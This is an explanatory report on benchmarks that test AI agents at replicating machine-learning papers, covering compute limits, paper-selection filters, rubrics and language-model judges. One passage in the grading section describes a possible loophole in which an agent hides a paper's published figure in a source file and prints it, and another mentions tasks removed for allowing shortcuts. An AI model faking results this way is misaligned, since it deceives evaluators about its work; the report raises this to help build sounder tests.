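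Other problems rarely arise on a single machine. Suppose, for illustration, that a GPU breaks down once every five years on average. Four GPUs would then have a breakdown about every 15 months, so most projects would finish without one. Ten thousand GPUs would have one about every four hours. Engineers running a job of that size have to repeatedly detect the failure, replace the chip and resume from a recent copy of the model without corrupting the result.

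Most academics cannot study failures in multi-machine jobs at full scale. In Khandelwal and colleagues' survey, 41% of respondents said their institution's cluster did not support jobs that run across several machines. One complained that the lack of connections between machines made it hard to fit models of more than 7 billion parameters. Researchers can simulate some failures on a few chips, but they have to know which ones to simulate.

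### How large the gap is

The usual measure of a training run is the number of floating-point operations it performs, meaning additions and multiplications of numbers with a decimal point. The formula is

operations = chips × peak rate × utilisation × seconds.

Utilisation is the fraction of the peak rate that the chips reach. It is well below 1 because chips spend a lot of time waiting for data.

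Take 96 H100-hours, the cap that Salunkhe and colleagues set for a RECLAIM task. An H100-hour is one hour of work by one H100, so this could be a single chip running for four days, or 345,600 seconds. An H100 has a peak rate of 989 trillion operations per second at the 16-bit precision often used in training. With 40% utilisation, the total is

1 × (989 × 10¹²) × 0.4 × 345,600 ≈ 1.4 × 10²⁰ operations.

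Four A100s running for a week would perform about 3 × 10²⁰, so the cap is roughly in line with what academics have.

Epoch AI, a research institute that keeps a database of AI models, estimates that the largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. That is about 3.6 million times what 96 H100-hours provide. Four A100s at the same utilisation would take around 32,000 years to complete the run.

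The assumptions about the chips matter little. H100s can run twice as fast at 8-bit precision, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* lists a peak of 1,979 trillion operations per second. Using that rate would halve the ratio to 1.8 million.

It matters more whether Grok 4 is the right model to compare with. Companies usually keep these numbers secret, and the developers of several models that Epoch AI examined had disclosed too little for a direct estimate. Someone may have completed a larger run without announcing it.

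Other leading models seem to have needed much less. On 4 December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released this year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, according to the Chinese news report *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (IT之家, 2026). On the forum LessWrong, backslashN adds in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) that the figure includes reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. Vladimir Nesov replies that "most" leaves room for the largest Claude models to have used more. A model just under the 10²⁶ line would have used about 730,000 times as much compute as 96 H100-hours provide.

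All these figures also describe only the final training run. Epoch AI leaves out the earlier experiments, which can use a great deal of computing power in total. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, says companies do them to be sure of the algorithm before they bet on a long and expensive run. Many of those experiments must be far smaller than the final run, or there would be little point in doing them first. The gap between an academic experiment and a company researcher's ordinary one is therefore much less than 3.6 million, but companies don't publish enough to say how much less.

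The gap between academic and frontier computing has probably grown. In Chen and colleagues' data, the median paper's hardware became about 14 times as fast between 2020 and 2025. Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, or roughly 3,000-fold over five years. If academics' runs took the same amount of time throughout, the gap widened by a factor of about 200.

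### Papers from companies

Company researchers also publish at these conferences, so the record includes work that a university couldn't afford. Their share of the papers has shrunk, according to Coakley and colleagues, but they still contribute larger experiments. Chen and colleagues found that experiments in papers with company authors used more computing power, even after adjusting for year, conference and topic.

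Company papers don't change the overall picture much. Even with them included, only 11.7% of the 2025 NLP papers that gave a GPU count used nine or more. A few published experiments are very large. In the foundation-model study, the median number of GPUs was four, but the mean was 46 and the standard deviation was 933, so at least a few papers must have used thousands. These papers most resemble work at a frontier AI company, but they are also the hardest to turn into tasks, because no benchmark builder could pay for an agent to repeat them.

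Frontier companies also seldom give outsiders enough detail to repeat the training of their best models. Allen and Taufer note that industry produced nearly 90% of notable AI models in 2024, while Epoch AI identified none from academia. In December 2026, Kaplan published a curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that shows how well Anthropic's models predict text after pretraining. Kaplan was responding to a similar curve from OpenAI, and remarked that labs rarely share this kind of data. The curves are useful to people who follow AI progress, but an agent couldn't reproduce them without the training data, the method and an enormous number of chips.

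Ordinary conference papers report more about their computing, but many still leave out basic details such as the GPU model. Among the NLP papers from 2025, 57% named a GPU model that Chen and colleagues could identify, and 49% also gave the number of GPUs. In 2020 the figures were about 30% and 15%. The type of organisation made little difference to whether a paper reported its hardware, so company authors don't seem much more secretive than academics about the work they choose to publish.

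Even a paper that names its GPUs may omit how long they ran, and a benchmark builder needs both to know how much computing a task will require. Salunkhe and colleagues could take the computing requirement directly from the paper for only 20 of RECLAIM's 100 tasks and had to estimate it for the other 80.

Builders who prefer well-known papers will get experiments that use slightly more computing power. Chen and colleagues found that 14.5% of papers in the top fifth by computing power were among the most cited tenth for their year and conference, compared with 9.1% of the rest. Papers with more GPUs were also somewhat more likely to win awards. But after adjusting for year, conference and topic, the researchers found that computing power explained only less than half a percentage point of the remaining variation in citations.

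## How benchmark builders choose papers

Reviewers and computing budgets influence which papers appear at a conference, and benchmark builders then discard most of those papers. They need results that an agent can reproduce on hardware the builders can afford, using data anyone can download, and they need a way to check whether the agent succeeded. Most of their selection rules come from these practical needs rather than from a view about which research matters, but the rules still favour some kinds of research over others.

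### PaperBench's eight filters

Starace and colleagues wanted PaperBench to represent current AI research, so they started from all the spotlight and oral papers at ICML 2024. They did the first round of filtering with a series of GPT-4o prompts.

The affiliation filter removed a paper if 75% or more of its authors seemed unlikely to be able to collaborate because of constraints on working with commercial labs or certain countries. A paper with four authors, for example, would be removed if three of them worked for such a lab. OpenAI used this filter because it needed one author of each paper to help with the paper's rubric under a formal agreement.

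Two filters concern the type of contribution. The first required at least one of a paper's contributions to be a substantial experiment that takes real engineering to replicate, which ruled out position papers and pure theory. The second excluded papers that mainly introduce a software framework or library, because they present no new experimental results and would need a different approach to replication.

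The hardware filter removed papers that need training across several machines, so that others could reproduce every remaining paper on a single machine. The data filter removed papers that depend on collecting data or labels from people, because replicating them would require new participants.

Starace and colleagues also excluded papers that depend on closed pretrained models such as GPT-4, Claude or PaLM. They required everything else a paper relies on to be easy to get and reasonably stable. For example, they would exclude a paper that relies on a frequently changing online service, unless they could replace the service or leave it out and still have an interesting paper.

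The last filter kept only papers detailed enough for someone to replicate the results from the text. Vague descriptions were among the most common obstacles Gundersen and colleagues encountered, so this filter makes the tasks more feasible but less typical of the literature.

OpenAI apparently did not apply the ban on closed models very strictly. One of the 20 chosen papers, *BBox-Adapter*, is about adapting "black-box" language models, whose inner workings the user can't see. OpenAI also gave its agents $1,000 of credit for its own commercial models in case a paper's experiments needed them.

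### Reading the survivors and finding the authors

The builders chose at random among the papers that passed, and read each one to catch problems that GPT-4o had missed. A person would probably notice if GPT-4o had wrongly let a paper through, but nobody would look again at a paper it had wrongly rejected. A language model may well wrongly reject unusual papers more often, because their methods and hardware are harder to recognise from a prompt. Starace and colleagues don't report how many papers each filter removed, so it is hard to tell how much this matters.

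They then wrote to 42 authors, stopping once 20 had agreed to help. Some of the other 22 may have refused, and others may not have answered in time.

Raff, too, heard back from only about half the authors he wrote to, and he could usually replicate the papers of those who replied. The authors who took part in PaperBench committed to much more than answering an email, since checking a rubric often took several rounds of feedback. Someone who has lost the code, or lost confidence in the result, has little reason to volunteer for that. The 20 papers are therefore probably easier to replicate than a random 20 that passed the same filters, even before the authors clarify anything.

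### Which filters remove company research

The affiliation filter, which removes papers because of where their authors work, is the one most specific to OpenAI's situation. OpenAI competes with many of the companies that publish at ICML, and it chose a method that needs an author's cooperation. RECLAIM has no such filter because its builders work at a university and a supercomputing centre and never needed the authors' permission.

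Some company research passes the affiliation filter. For example, a paper by a doctoral student on an internship, a university supervisor and two company colleagues would pass at the 75% threshold. The filter mostly removes papers written only by a company's own staff, which are also the most likely to resemble ordinary research inside that company.

The hardware and closed-model filters also exclude many company papers, although neither criterion refers to companies. Large training runs need many machines, and company staff often study their own unreleased models. The hardware filter also removes university papers that need two machines, but the previous section suggests there are fewer of those. The filter on human data probably removes much of the work on human feedback, in which developers train a model on people's preferences between its answers.

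All of this concerns only the papers that companies choose to publish in the first place.

### The 20 chosen papers

PaperBench has eight oral and 12 spotlight papers. Starace and colleagues list them under 12 ICML topics, some of which overlap. Sorting them more coarsely, by title and topic, gives roughly this picture:

| Subject | Papers | Typical experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Image recognition and generation | 6 | Adapt an existing image model to new data, or test how well it copes with unfamiliar images |
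| Language models | 5 | Fine-tune, shrink, steer or analyse an existing model |
| Reinforcement learning | 4 | Train a program by trial and error in a simulated environment |
| Probabilistic inference | 3 | Estimate the unknown quantities in a statistical model or simulator |
| Selecting training data | 1 | Find a small subset of the data that trains a model nearly as well |
| Neural networks for physics | 1 | Train small networks to solve differential equations |

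About 11 of the 20 start from a model that someone else has trained, and most of the others train a small model from scratch. Academics told Khandelwal and colleagues that they use their GPUs in a similar way. This is unsurprising, since the hardware filter keeps experiments that academics can run.

PaperBench weights its 20 papers equally, so the four on reinforcement learning in simulated environments count for a fifth of the score. None of the papers covers pretraining a language model, keeping a training run going across many machines, or cleaning the large text collections used in pretraining, although the paper on selecting training data is the closest to that last topic. The set includes alignment research in the form of a study of how a common training method makes a language model produce less toxic text.

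With only 20 papers, some subjects will be missing by chance. If a subject makes up 5% of the eligible papers, a random sample of 20 has about a 36% chance (0.95²⁰) of containing none of them. None of the titles is obviously about speech, for example, and chance alone could explain that. Training across several machines is missing because the selection rules exclude it, so a larger sample chosen by the same rules would still contain none.

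The hardware filter also admits a paper that needs eight large GPUs in one machine, but OpenAI's agents had a single A10. This probably made little difference in OpenAI's first experiments, because the scripts the agents submitted ran for only 5.5 minutes on average. More capable agents, which try to run the whole experiment, are more likely to be limited by the hardware.

### CORE-Bench and code that already runs

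Siegel and colleagues wanted about a hundred papers from several disciplines, each with results they had reproduced themselves. Because checking one ordinary paper can take a few hours, they used papers from CodeOcean, whose "capsules" bundle a paper's code with the software environment it needs, so most run with little effort.

CORE-Bench uses 90 of CodeOcean's 5,090 capsules, so its 270 tasks come from only 90 independent pieces of research: 37 from computer science, 28 from social science and 25 from medicine. The builders aimed for similar numbers from each discipline to see how an agent's accuracy changes between fields, but medicine and social science had far fewer capsules to choose from. They took about 3% of the 1,259 computer science capsules written in Python or R and about 20% of the 128 medical ones, so a medical capsule was more than six times as likely to be chosen.

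The ten selection criteria include the choice of disciplines and programming languages. Each capsule also had to belong to a publicly accessible paper and contain a README file with instructions. The remaining criteria make the work manageable:

- The code finishes in under 45 minutes on CodeOcean's hardware, and the capsule is smaller than 10 GB.
- A fairly simple command runs it.
- The output has clear labels, so that a question can refer to a particular figure or table.
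- The results vary little from run to run.
- The builders could reproduce the results on their own computers.

The builders required low variance between runs, so they rejected a capsule that reported a "spike probability" of 0.42 on the first run and 0.78 on the second. They had good reason to leave it out, because no question about that number could have a single right answer. But a researcher would need to notice and investigate a result that varies that much. In the finished benchmark, the answer varies at all between runs for only 17 of the 181 questions.

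The 45-minute limit excludes much of modern machine learning, even at the scale universities can afford. Khandelwal and colleagues' smallest pretraining example takes a day on eight H100s. A capsule can still contain a trained model and a short script that tests it, but then the agent reproduces only the test.

Siegel and colleagues saw no need to include irreproducible papers in CORE-Bench because it measures whether an agent can rerun code and find the results, not whether the published numbers are correct. The choice is reasonable for that purpose, since if nobody can get the code to run, there is no reference answer to compare with the agent's.

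Salunkhe and colleagues object that such a benchmark can't show what happens with papers that never came with working code. They note that most benchmarks of this kind share this limitation, since their builders usually keep only papers whose code is public and already runs. An agent working on CORE-Bench also never has to conclude that a paper's code is beyond repair, so it can safely keep trying. That would be a poor habit in a real laboratory, because some code isn't worth fixing.

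### RECLAIM from 3,414 papers to 100

Salunkhe and colleagues began with the 3,414 NeurIPS 2025 papers they could match to a preprint on arXiv, leaving out at least a third of the papers accepted that year. They needed the preprints to get the papers' source files, which are easier for a language model to read than a PDF.

The benchmark builders drew a random sample of 1,000 papers and gave them to a classifier, an agent built on the language model MiniMax-M2.7. The agent read each paper, identified the main empirical claim, and searched GitHub, Hugging Face and the supplementary files for the authors' code, data and model weights. It fully verified 687 papers. The builders then removed those that had no experiments or whose essential data was unavailable, which left 620.

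They chose 200 of these papers for auditors to check by hand. The auditors opened the evidence for every release the classifier had recorded and corrected its mistakes. They took particular care with papers that seemed to have no code, because a failed search doesn't prove that none exists. A second language model searched the web for code that the first had missed. The final benchmark contains 100 papers, with another 14 set aside for development.

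This procedure has two advantages over PaperBench's. The first 1,000 papers were a random sample of all the papers with preprints, so their selection didn't depend on the luck of being chosen as a spotlight. Salunkhe and colleagues also publish the numbers at each stage, so readers can see where papers dropped out. The largest unexplained loss is the 313 papers that the classifier couldn't fully verify.

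### What the authors had released

A simple score decides a paper's release tier:

score = 2 × (no code) + 1 × (no weights) + 3 × (no data).

A paper goes into Run if its code, weights and data are all available, and into Retrain if only the weights are missing. Papers without code go into Reimplement, whether or not they have weights, as long as their data is available. If the data is missing, the paper is blocked. Standard public data sets count as available, but anything behind a paywall, a sign-up form or a request for permission counts as missing.

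Of the 687 verified papers, 33% belong in Run, 44% in Retrain and 13% in Reimplement. Another 5% are blocked, and the remaining 5% have no experiments to reproduce. These shares come from the classifier alone, because people checked only the 200 papers in the later pool.

About 77% of the verified papers came with accessible code and data. Coakley and colleagues found that 69% of empirical papers from 2024 had open code, judging by the papers' text. The two figures are plausibly consistent, since the 77% comes from a later year and a more thorough search that included supplementary files. A less thorough search can produce a much lower figure. Salunkhe and colleagues cite a count of papers at three 2024 conferences in which only 19.5% had a GitHub link in their preprint's abstract.

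The 313 unverified papers leave more uncertainty than these percentages suggest. If the classifier tended to get stuck on papers with missing or disorganised releases, the reported 77% would probably be too high. The share for the whole sample would be about 53% if none of the 313 had usable code and about 84% if all of them did. The true share is probably well inside that range.

The tiers also describe what is available, which doesn't exactly match what an agent has to do. SharpZO, the method for adapting image-and-text models, is in the Run tier because the weights of CLIP, the model it starts from, are public, but the agent still has to do the adaptation. One Retrain task involves finding the bias of a statistical estimator and needs almost no GPU time. It is probably in Retrain because there were no weights to release.

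RECLAIM includes nearly equal numbers of papers from its three main tiers, with 34 in Run and 33 in each of the others. Sampling in proportion to the conference would have included only about a dozen papers without code, too few to say much about that tier. The drawback is that papers without code are overrepresented, making up a third of the benchmark but only about an eighth of the verified papers.

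### The compute cap and the cheapest-first rule

For each paper in RECLAIM, Salunkhe and colleagues choose as the match target the experiment that needs the least compute but still supports the paper's main claim. No match target needs more than an estimated 96 H100-hours. A paper that reports both a small and a very large model can therefore qualify with the small one.

Benchmarks can also include large-scale work through the Run tier, but they usually leave out the large-scale part. In one task, the agent has to find the score of an already trained model, ParScale, on a set of school mathematics problems, which takes an estimated 18 H100-hours. The agent has to run and grade the model correctly, but it skips the training, which would have been most of the computing and much of the difficulty.

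To fill the pool of 200, the builders divided the eligible papers into 12 groups by tier and estimated compute, and set a quota for each group. Within each group, they first took the papers that needed the least compute. Four groups had quotas large enough to include every paper, so the order affected the selection only in the other eight. All 13 papers chosen from the lowest-compute group in the Retrain tier had an estimate of zero GPU-hours, while the median for the 215 papers in that group was one GPU-hour.

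The pool over-represents papers that need a lot of compute. Its median estimate was 14.78 H100-hours, compared with 3.95 among all 620 eligible papers, because the quotas for the more compute-heavy groups brought in so many of these papers. Within most groups, however, the papers need less compute than a random draw would. Salunkhe and colleagues report both biases. The pool also includes some simple experiments that need hardly any compute.

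The final 100 papers shift back towards experiments that need little compute, with 59 estimated at no more than 8 H100-hours and only 12 above 32. Compute also differs between the tiers, averaging an estimated 4 H100-hours or so in Run, 12 in Retrain and 19 in Reimplement. Comparing agents across tiers therefore also means comparing low-compute experiments with higher-compute ones, even though the tiers have almost the same number of papers.

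These estimates are rough. The builders flagged 50 of the 200 for review, and an automatic check of the arithmetic changed 13.

Salunkhe and colleagues also removed 15 papers from the audit pool whose experiments needed a paid or closed model that the agent could reach only through a commercial interface. They did this to limit the cost of each task and be able to express it in GPU-hours. Fifteen out of 200 is a small loss overall, but it must fall heavily on research that tests how the strongest commercial models behave or builds agents on top of them, because researchers usually have no other way to use those models. The rules of both PaperBench and RECLAIM therefore exclude much of the published research that deals directly with the products of frontier AI companies.

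### Builders who made other choices

*EXP-Bench* (Kon, Liu and colleagues, 2025) includes several kinds of paper that PaperBench leaves out. Its 461 tasks come from 51 papers at NeurIPS 2024 and ICLR 2024. The agent gets a research question, an outline of the method and the paper's code with the key scripts removed, but not the paper itself.

Some of the 51 papers describe software libraries, such as TorchRL, a toolkit for reinforcement learning. Several of the papers require access to OpenAI's commercial models. One paper is about reducing the time chips sit idle in pipeline parallelism, which spreads a model's layers over several chips. That topic is much closer to the daily work of training a large model than anything in PaperBench.

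But hardware still limits what agents can replicate. The pipeline paper lists eight GPUs as a requirement, and Kon and colleagues gave their agents four, for at most 40 minutes per task. An agent can show that it understands what to change in the code but can't repeat the experiment at its original scale.

EXP-Bench also favours popular papers. Its builders used citation counts and GitHub activity to look for influential work that they could probably reproduce. All 24 ICLR papers have more than 100 GitHub stars, which users give to code they like or want to find again, but their citation counts go as low as 12. Code with hundreds of users has usually had its worst bugs reported and fixed, so it is probably tidier than the code behind a typical paper. Popularity also raises the risk of contamination, because people copy and discuss such code online.

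*LMR-BENCH* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2025) relies much more on human choice. Twelve researchers picked 23 papers from the previous five years of leading conferences on natural language processing. They wanted papers that propose a method, describe it clearly and have well-maintained code. They reran the code and dropped any paper whose code had errors they couldn't resolve. They then removed selected functions, which the agent must rewrite from the paper's description. This tests cleanly whether an agent can turn a described method into working code, and it needs very little computing. But most of the surrounding program is already written and known to work, so the agent avoids the decisions that take up much of the work of replicating a paper from its text alone.

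Papers can also come from journals, though the proportion that builders keep is no higher. *NatureBench* (2026) started with about 5,500 items from ten journals in the Nature family and ended with 90 tasks. Its builders discarded anything that wasn't a research article, which left about 2,500, and then required a machine learning problem, a public data set of at most 50 GB and a score that a program could calculate. About 200 papers met these conditions.

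NatureBench's builders also required each paper to claim the best result so far on some measure of quality. Improvements in speed or cost didn't count, although a company might value them more than a small gain in accuracy. NatureBench doesn't test replication, because the agent never sees the paper's method and tries to match or beat the paper's result with a method of its own. But its builders had to make many of the same choices as the builders of replication benchmarks.

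### Using agents to find bad tasks

Some faults in a task appear only when an agent gets far enough to run into them. NatureBench's builders had about 160 finished tasks when they began testing them with strong models. In one of these trials, the agent received the original paper and tried to reproduce its method, which exposed missing data, faulty scoring programs and task descriptions that didn't match the paper. After people reviewed the findings, the builders dropped 45 tasks for serious defects at this step alone.

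CORE-Bench's maintainers ran a similar check after its release. According to *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), they examined the logs of agents working on 45 original tasks and 27 new candidates, and removed or edited tasks that contained errors or allowed shortcuts. Weaker agents had seldom got far enough to encounter these problems.

This kind of check improves a benchmark, but it can also make agents look slightly better than they are. If builders look most closely at the tasks that strong agents fail, they will find more faults there, and the tasks they remove will tend to be difficult ones. NatureBench's builders tried to guard against this by keeping low-scoring tasks when they could find nothing wrong with them.

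The table below compares the six benchmarks. The compute limits for CORE-Bench and RECLAIM determined which papers could be included, while the times listed for PaperBench, EXP-Bench and NatureBench are limits on the agent's work. PaperBench's own rules set no limit, so its entry describes OpenAI's runs.

| Benchmark | Source of papers | Papers | Authors' code | Compute limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
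| PaperBench | ICML 2024 spotlights and orals | 20 | Not required, and the agent may not use it | Single-machine papers only; 12 hours on one A10 |
| CORE-Bench | CodeOcean capsules from three disciplines | 90 | Required, and must already run | Code finishes in under 45 minutes |
| RECLAIM | NeurIPS 2025 papers with preprints | 100 | Not required; the agent gets whatever exists | 96 H100-hours |
| EXP-Bench | NeurIPS 2024 and ICLR 2024 | 51 | Required; the agent gets it without key scripts | 40 minutes on four A40s |
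| LMR-Bench | Five language-processing conferences | 23 | Required, and must already run; the agent rewrites missing functions | None stated |
| NatureBench | Nature-family journals, 2022–2025 | 90 | Not required; the agent sees neither code nor method | 4 hours on at most one GPU |

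## Turning a paper into a graded task

After choosing a paper, builders have to decide what to give the agent, what counts as success and how to check it. These decisions can make the same paper an easy task or a very hard one, and determine which research skills a score reflects.

### What the agent gets

Starace and colleagues wrote PaperBench's addenda, the clarifications agents get with each paper, while writing the rubrics. Two research engineers drafted each rubric and then went through it with one of the paper's authors. Whenever something about the method or results was unclear, they added the author's clarification to the addendum. The addendum also identifies which parts of the paper the agent can ignore.

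An addendum that supplies details missing from the paper can help a great deal. Suppose a paper doesn't explain how the data was split between training and testing. Someone replicating it from the text has to notice the gap, guess the split and run the experiment. If the result then disagrees with the paper, the cause could be the guess, a bug or a mistake in the paper. One sentence in an addendum removes this problem. In Gundersen and colleagues' study, gaps of this kind usually caused the replication to fail.

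Real replicators can also email a paper's authors, but they have to work out what to ask and may get no reply. A PaperBench agent starts with answers to questions that came up while people were deciding exactly how to grade the paper. Those are probably the questions that matter most for the agent's score.

OpenAI had good reason to provide the addenda, since it would be unfair to fail an agent over a detail that the paper leaves out. But with the addenda, PaperBench mainly tests whether an agent can carry out a clearly explained method. The agent does much less of the work of interpreting vague papers, which is a large part of real replication.

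Salunkhe and colleagues give RECLAIM's agents no clarifications from the papers' authors. An agent gets the paper's source files, any supplement, and links to whatever the authors released, and it has to set up everything else. Its working environment doesn't include PyTorch, a library that much machine learning code relies on, and some software packages have no ready-made version for the computers' ARM processors. In the Run tier, where the authors released everything, the agent MiniMax-M2.7 failed on eight papers because of problems building or installing software, five of them because a package had no ARM version. DeepSeek-V4-Flash encountered the same missing packages, and on one paper it solved the problem by building the package from source.

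Getting someone else's code to run on unfamiliar hardware is a useful research skill that CORE-Bench's ready-to-run capsules hardly test. The drawback of testing it is that some of RECLAIM's failures depend on which computers its builders had.

RECLAIM also gives the agent a budget of 8, 32 or 96 H100-hours for each task, and the agent decides how many chips to reserve and for how long. Time on a reserved chip counts against the budget even while the agent is thinking.

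Released material can also mislead an agent. For seven of the papers, a released configuration file or model description gives a different setting from the paper. The agent has to notice the conflict and work out which setting produced the published number. An agent given only the paper never faces this problem, although it is common for people who build on others' code.

### A tree of requirements

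PaperBench's rubrics break each paper down into smaller and smaller pieces. The top requirement is that the agent has reproduced the paper's main contributions. Below it come the individual contributions, then the methods and experiments behind each one. At the bottom are items specific enough for an expert who knows the paper to check in less than 15 minutes. The judge passes or fails each bottom item, and there are three types:

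| Type | What the judge decides | Items | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code Development | Whether the source code contains a correct implementation | 3,674 | 44% |
| Execution | Whether running the agent's script carried out this step | 4,076 | 49% |
| Result Match | Whether the outcome agrees with the paper | 566 | 7% |

The counts add up to the full 8,316. Only about one item in 15 concerns the paper's actual results.

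The two item types other than results give credit for partial progress. Starace and colleagues could have used result items alone, because an agent that obtains all of a paper's results has by definition replicated it. But results are the hardest items to get, so most attempts would have scored close to zero, and nobody could have told a promising attempt from a hopeless one. Code items alone wouldn't be enough either, since it is often impossible to tell whether code is correct without running it.

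To get from passes and failures to a score, the grading program works up the tree. Each item scores 1 or 0. Each parent's score is the weighted mean of its children's scores:

parent's score = (w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ),

where sᵢ is the score of child i and wᵢ is its weight. The weights reflect how important each piece is to the paper, which may have little to do with how difficult it is. The score at the top of the tree is the agent's score for the paper.

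Here is a small tree based on the forgetting paper, with invented weights and grades:

| Branch | Item | Type | Weight | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Forecasting method (weight 1) | Four parts of the forecasting code | Code Development | 1 each | 3 pass, 1 fails |
| B. Effect of the frequency prior (weight 2) | Code for the version without the prior | Code Development | 1 | Pass |
| | Both versions run in all seven setups | Execution | 1 | Pass |
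| | F1 falls in every setup without the prior | Result Match | 2 | Fail |

Branch A scores (1 + 1 + 1 + 0)/4 = 0.75. Branch B scores (1×1 + 1×1 + 2×0)/4 = 0.5. The whole tree scores

(1 × 0.75 + 2 × 0.5)/3 ≈ 0.58.

The agent has passed five of the seven items, or 71%, but its score is only 58% because one of the two items it missed, the result, carries a third of the total weight.

Item counts in the real rubrics can be just as misleading. The paper on neural networks for physics has 1,963 items, nearly a quarter of the benchmark's total, and 1,815 of them are about whether some step ran. But the paper counts for a twentieth of the benchmark score, because all papers are weighted equally. Result items make up 7% of all items, but their average share per paper is 14%. The weights inside each rubric tree could make their true share of the score higher or lower than 14%.

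In OpenAI's tests on PaperBench, one agent averaged 43.3% on code, 4.5% on execution and zero on results, for an overall score of 24.4%. These scores suggest that code carries around half the weight. An agent can therefore get a respectable score without reproducing any of a paper's results.

Rubrics cover a paper broadly. An agent has to build the baselines and ablations as well as the main method, and it can't see the rubric, so it has to work out which experiments matter. But someone has to choose the rubric's weights, and Starace and colleagues acknowledge that different rubrics for the same papers would be just as valid. The agent is also graded on following the paper's methods, so it may lose credit for replacing a clumsy method with a better one.

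OpenAI also offers a cheaper version, PaperBench Code-Dev, which skips the rerun and grades only the code items. It needs no GPU, but its scores correlate only weakly with scores on the full benchmark (0.48 for the one model OpenAI checked).

### One number per paper

A RECLAIM task has a single match target, taken from the least expensive experiment that supports the paper's main claim. The builders record the experiment's settings, the measure, the published value and how close to that value a replication must come.

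SharpZO adapts an image-and-text model by only running it forwards to get answers, whereas training normally also runs the model backwards to work out how to change each setting. The task's match target is the published accuracy of 79.42% on satellite images, which comes from an experiment with 16 labelled examples of each kind of image. Salunkhe and colleagues estimate that the experiment takes 0.07 H100-hours, or about four minutes on one chip.

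RECLAIM gives the agent the number, 79.42%, at the start but withholds the settings that produced it. The agent has to work out the model, data and options from the paper. It may use any faithful method to reach the number, including one the original researchers never tried.

A single target requires the agent to finish. Well-written code that never produces a number might earn substantial credit under PaperBench's rubric, but the paper doesn't count as reproduced under RECLAIM. The agent also can't make up for a failed main experiment by doing well on easier parts of the paper.

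The drawback is that the task leaves out most of the paper. SharpZO claims to improve on earlier ways of adapting such models. An accuracy of 79.42% doesn't establish an improvement unless someone also measures a rival method, and the match target doesn't require that. For some other papers the target is a direction or a range, which can capture a comparison better. Under the same rule, the task for the forgetting paper might well include only the least expensive of its seven setups, and the agent wouldn't have to check whether the finding held in the other six.

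PaperBench gives partial credit for a whole research project, while RECLAIM gives credit for completing one experiment. An agent could therefore score low on PaperBench and high on RECLAIM.

### Beating the authors' own code

Builders can also remove a paper's main idea from its code and ask the agent to come up with something better. *FrontierCS 2* (Mang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes 48 tasks from 13 areas of computer science, and 15 of the tasks concern machine learning or the systems that run it. For all but one task, the builders start with the code that a paper's authors released and delete only the part that implements the paper's contribution. The agent then has five hours to write a replacement that beats the deleted code.

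One task comes from SVG-EAR, a method for speeding up models that generate video. These models spend most of their time on attention, a calculation that relates each part of the video to the other parts. SVG-EAR calculates attention exactly for the blocks where an estimate would be most wrong, and estimates the rest. The task's builders removed the code that chooses the blocks and does the estimating, but left the functions' names and the lines that call them. A replacement must take no more than 0.96 times as long as the authors' version and stay within narrow limits on three measures of image quality.

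The agent can submit attempts as it works and gets back a score on a set of practice cases. At the end it picks one version, which the builders test on cases the agent has never seen. The agent passes only if that version meets the target on every measure in every case.

The best of the 12 agents Mang and colleagues tested, Claude Opus 5.5, passed 58% of the tasks. All 12 agents failed the same 16 tasks. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Agents Beat Published Researchers' Code in 28 of 48 Tests* that by early December the leaderboard had grown to 20 models and Claude Opus 5.5 still led with 28 passes. Two Gemini 4 models had 26 each.

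These pass rates come from a very strict rule. No run passed the SVG-EAR task, but GPT-6 Astra produced video faster than the authors' code on every clip, and its images were closer on average to those from the full calculation. It failed because image quality in two clips fell outside the limits. More generally, most of the runs that beat the authors' code on the overall score still missed the target on some measure or test case.

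FrontierCS 2 rewards agents for departing from the paper. In one task, Muse Wonder 1.0 had to improve a system that lets people look up a database entry without the database's owner learning which one. It replaced part of every reply with two checksums, a technique that disk arrays use to recover lost data. According to Faisal, this made each lookup 27% smaller. Under a rubric written around the paper's method, this would probably have counted as a mistake, but the change is closer to what a company wants from a researcher than an exact copy of the original.

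In other ways the tasks are narrower than replication. The builders have already found the part of the program worth improving, and the agent may edit only the files that contained it. It doesn't have to write the rest of the program or decide what to measure. The agent can also assume that a good solution exists, because the authors found one.

The design also needs papers whose contribution is code that improves a metric. A paper that explains why a training method works would have little to delete. One example is the study in PaperBench of how a model learns to produce less toxic text.

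### Checking the work

A program can grade FrontierCS 2 by measuring speed and quality, so no one has to interpret the results. But the measurements can take a lot of computing power. In the SVG-EAR task, the agent may use up to 15 H100-hours for its own experiments, while the budget for scoring its submissions is 364 H100-hours.

PaperBench's rerun on a fresh machine catches programs that worked only because of something the agent had installed or left on its original machine. If there is no script to run, the agent fails all the Execution and Result Match items, however good its code is.

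A rerun can't prove that a program actually calculated its output. PaperBench gives its judge the script, the log and the output files when grading a result, but not the rest of the source code. An agent could in principle hide the published figure in a source file and have the script print it. Grading the code items might expose this, but Starace and colleagues say they can't yet rule out loopholes.

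People could grade these attempts more accurately than a language model, but it took experts tens of hours per paper in OpenAI's early trials. Even at 12 hours and $100 an hour, one attempt would cost $1,200 to grade. OpenAI's judge, the language model o3-mini, does it for about $66. A stronger model, o1, cost about $830 per attempt and was hardly any more accurate. The judge grades one requirement at a time, using the paper, the addenda and the most relevant files from the agent's work.

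To measure the accuracy of its judge, OpenAI had people grade partial replications of five papers and compared their decisions with the judge's. It reports the agreement as an F1 score, the measure that Jin and Ren used for their forecasts. *Precision* is the share of the judge's passes that the human grader also passed. *Recall* is the share of the human grader's passes that the judge found. F1 combines them:

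F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

The judge's F1 score is 1 if the judge and the human pass exactly the same items, and it falls if the judge is too generous or too strict. OpenAI's judge scored 0.83, while random guessing scored 0.49.

The judge's F1 score was 0.94 on results, 0.82 on execution and 0.72 on code. This makes sense because comparing two numbers is easier than deciding whether a long program correctly implements a method. The code items seem to carry around half the weight, so much of a PaperBench score comes from the decisions the judge is worst at.

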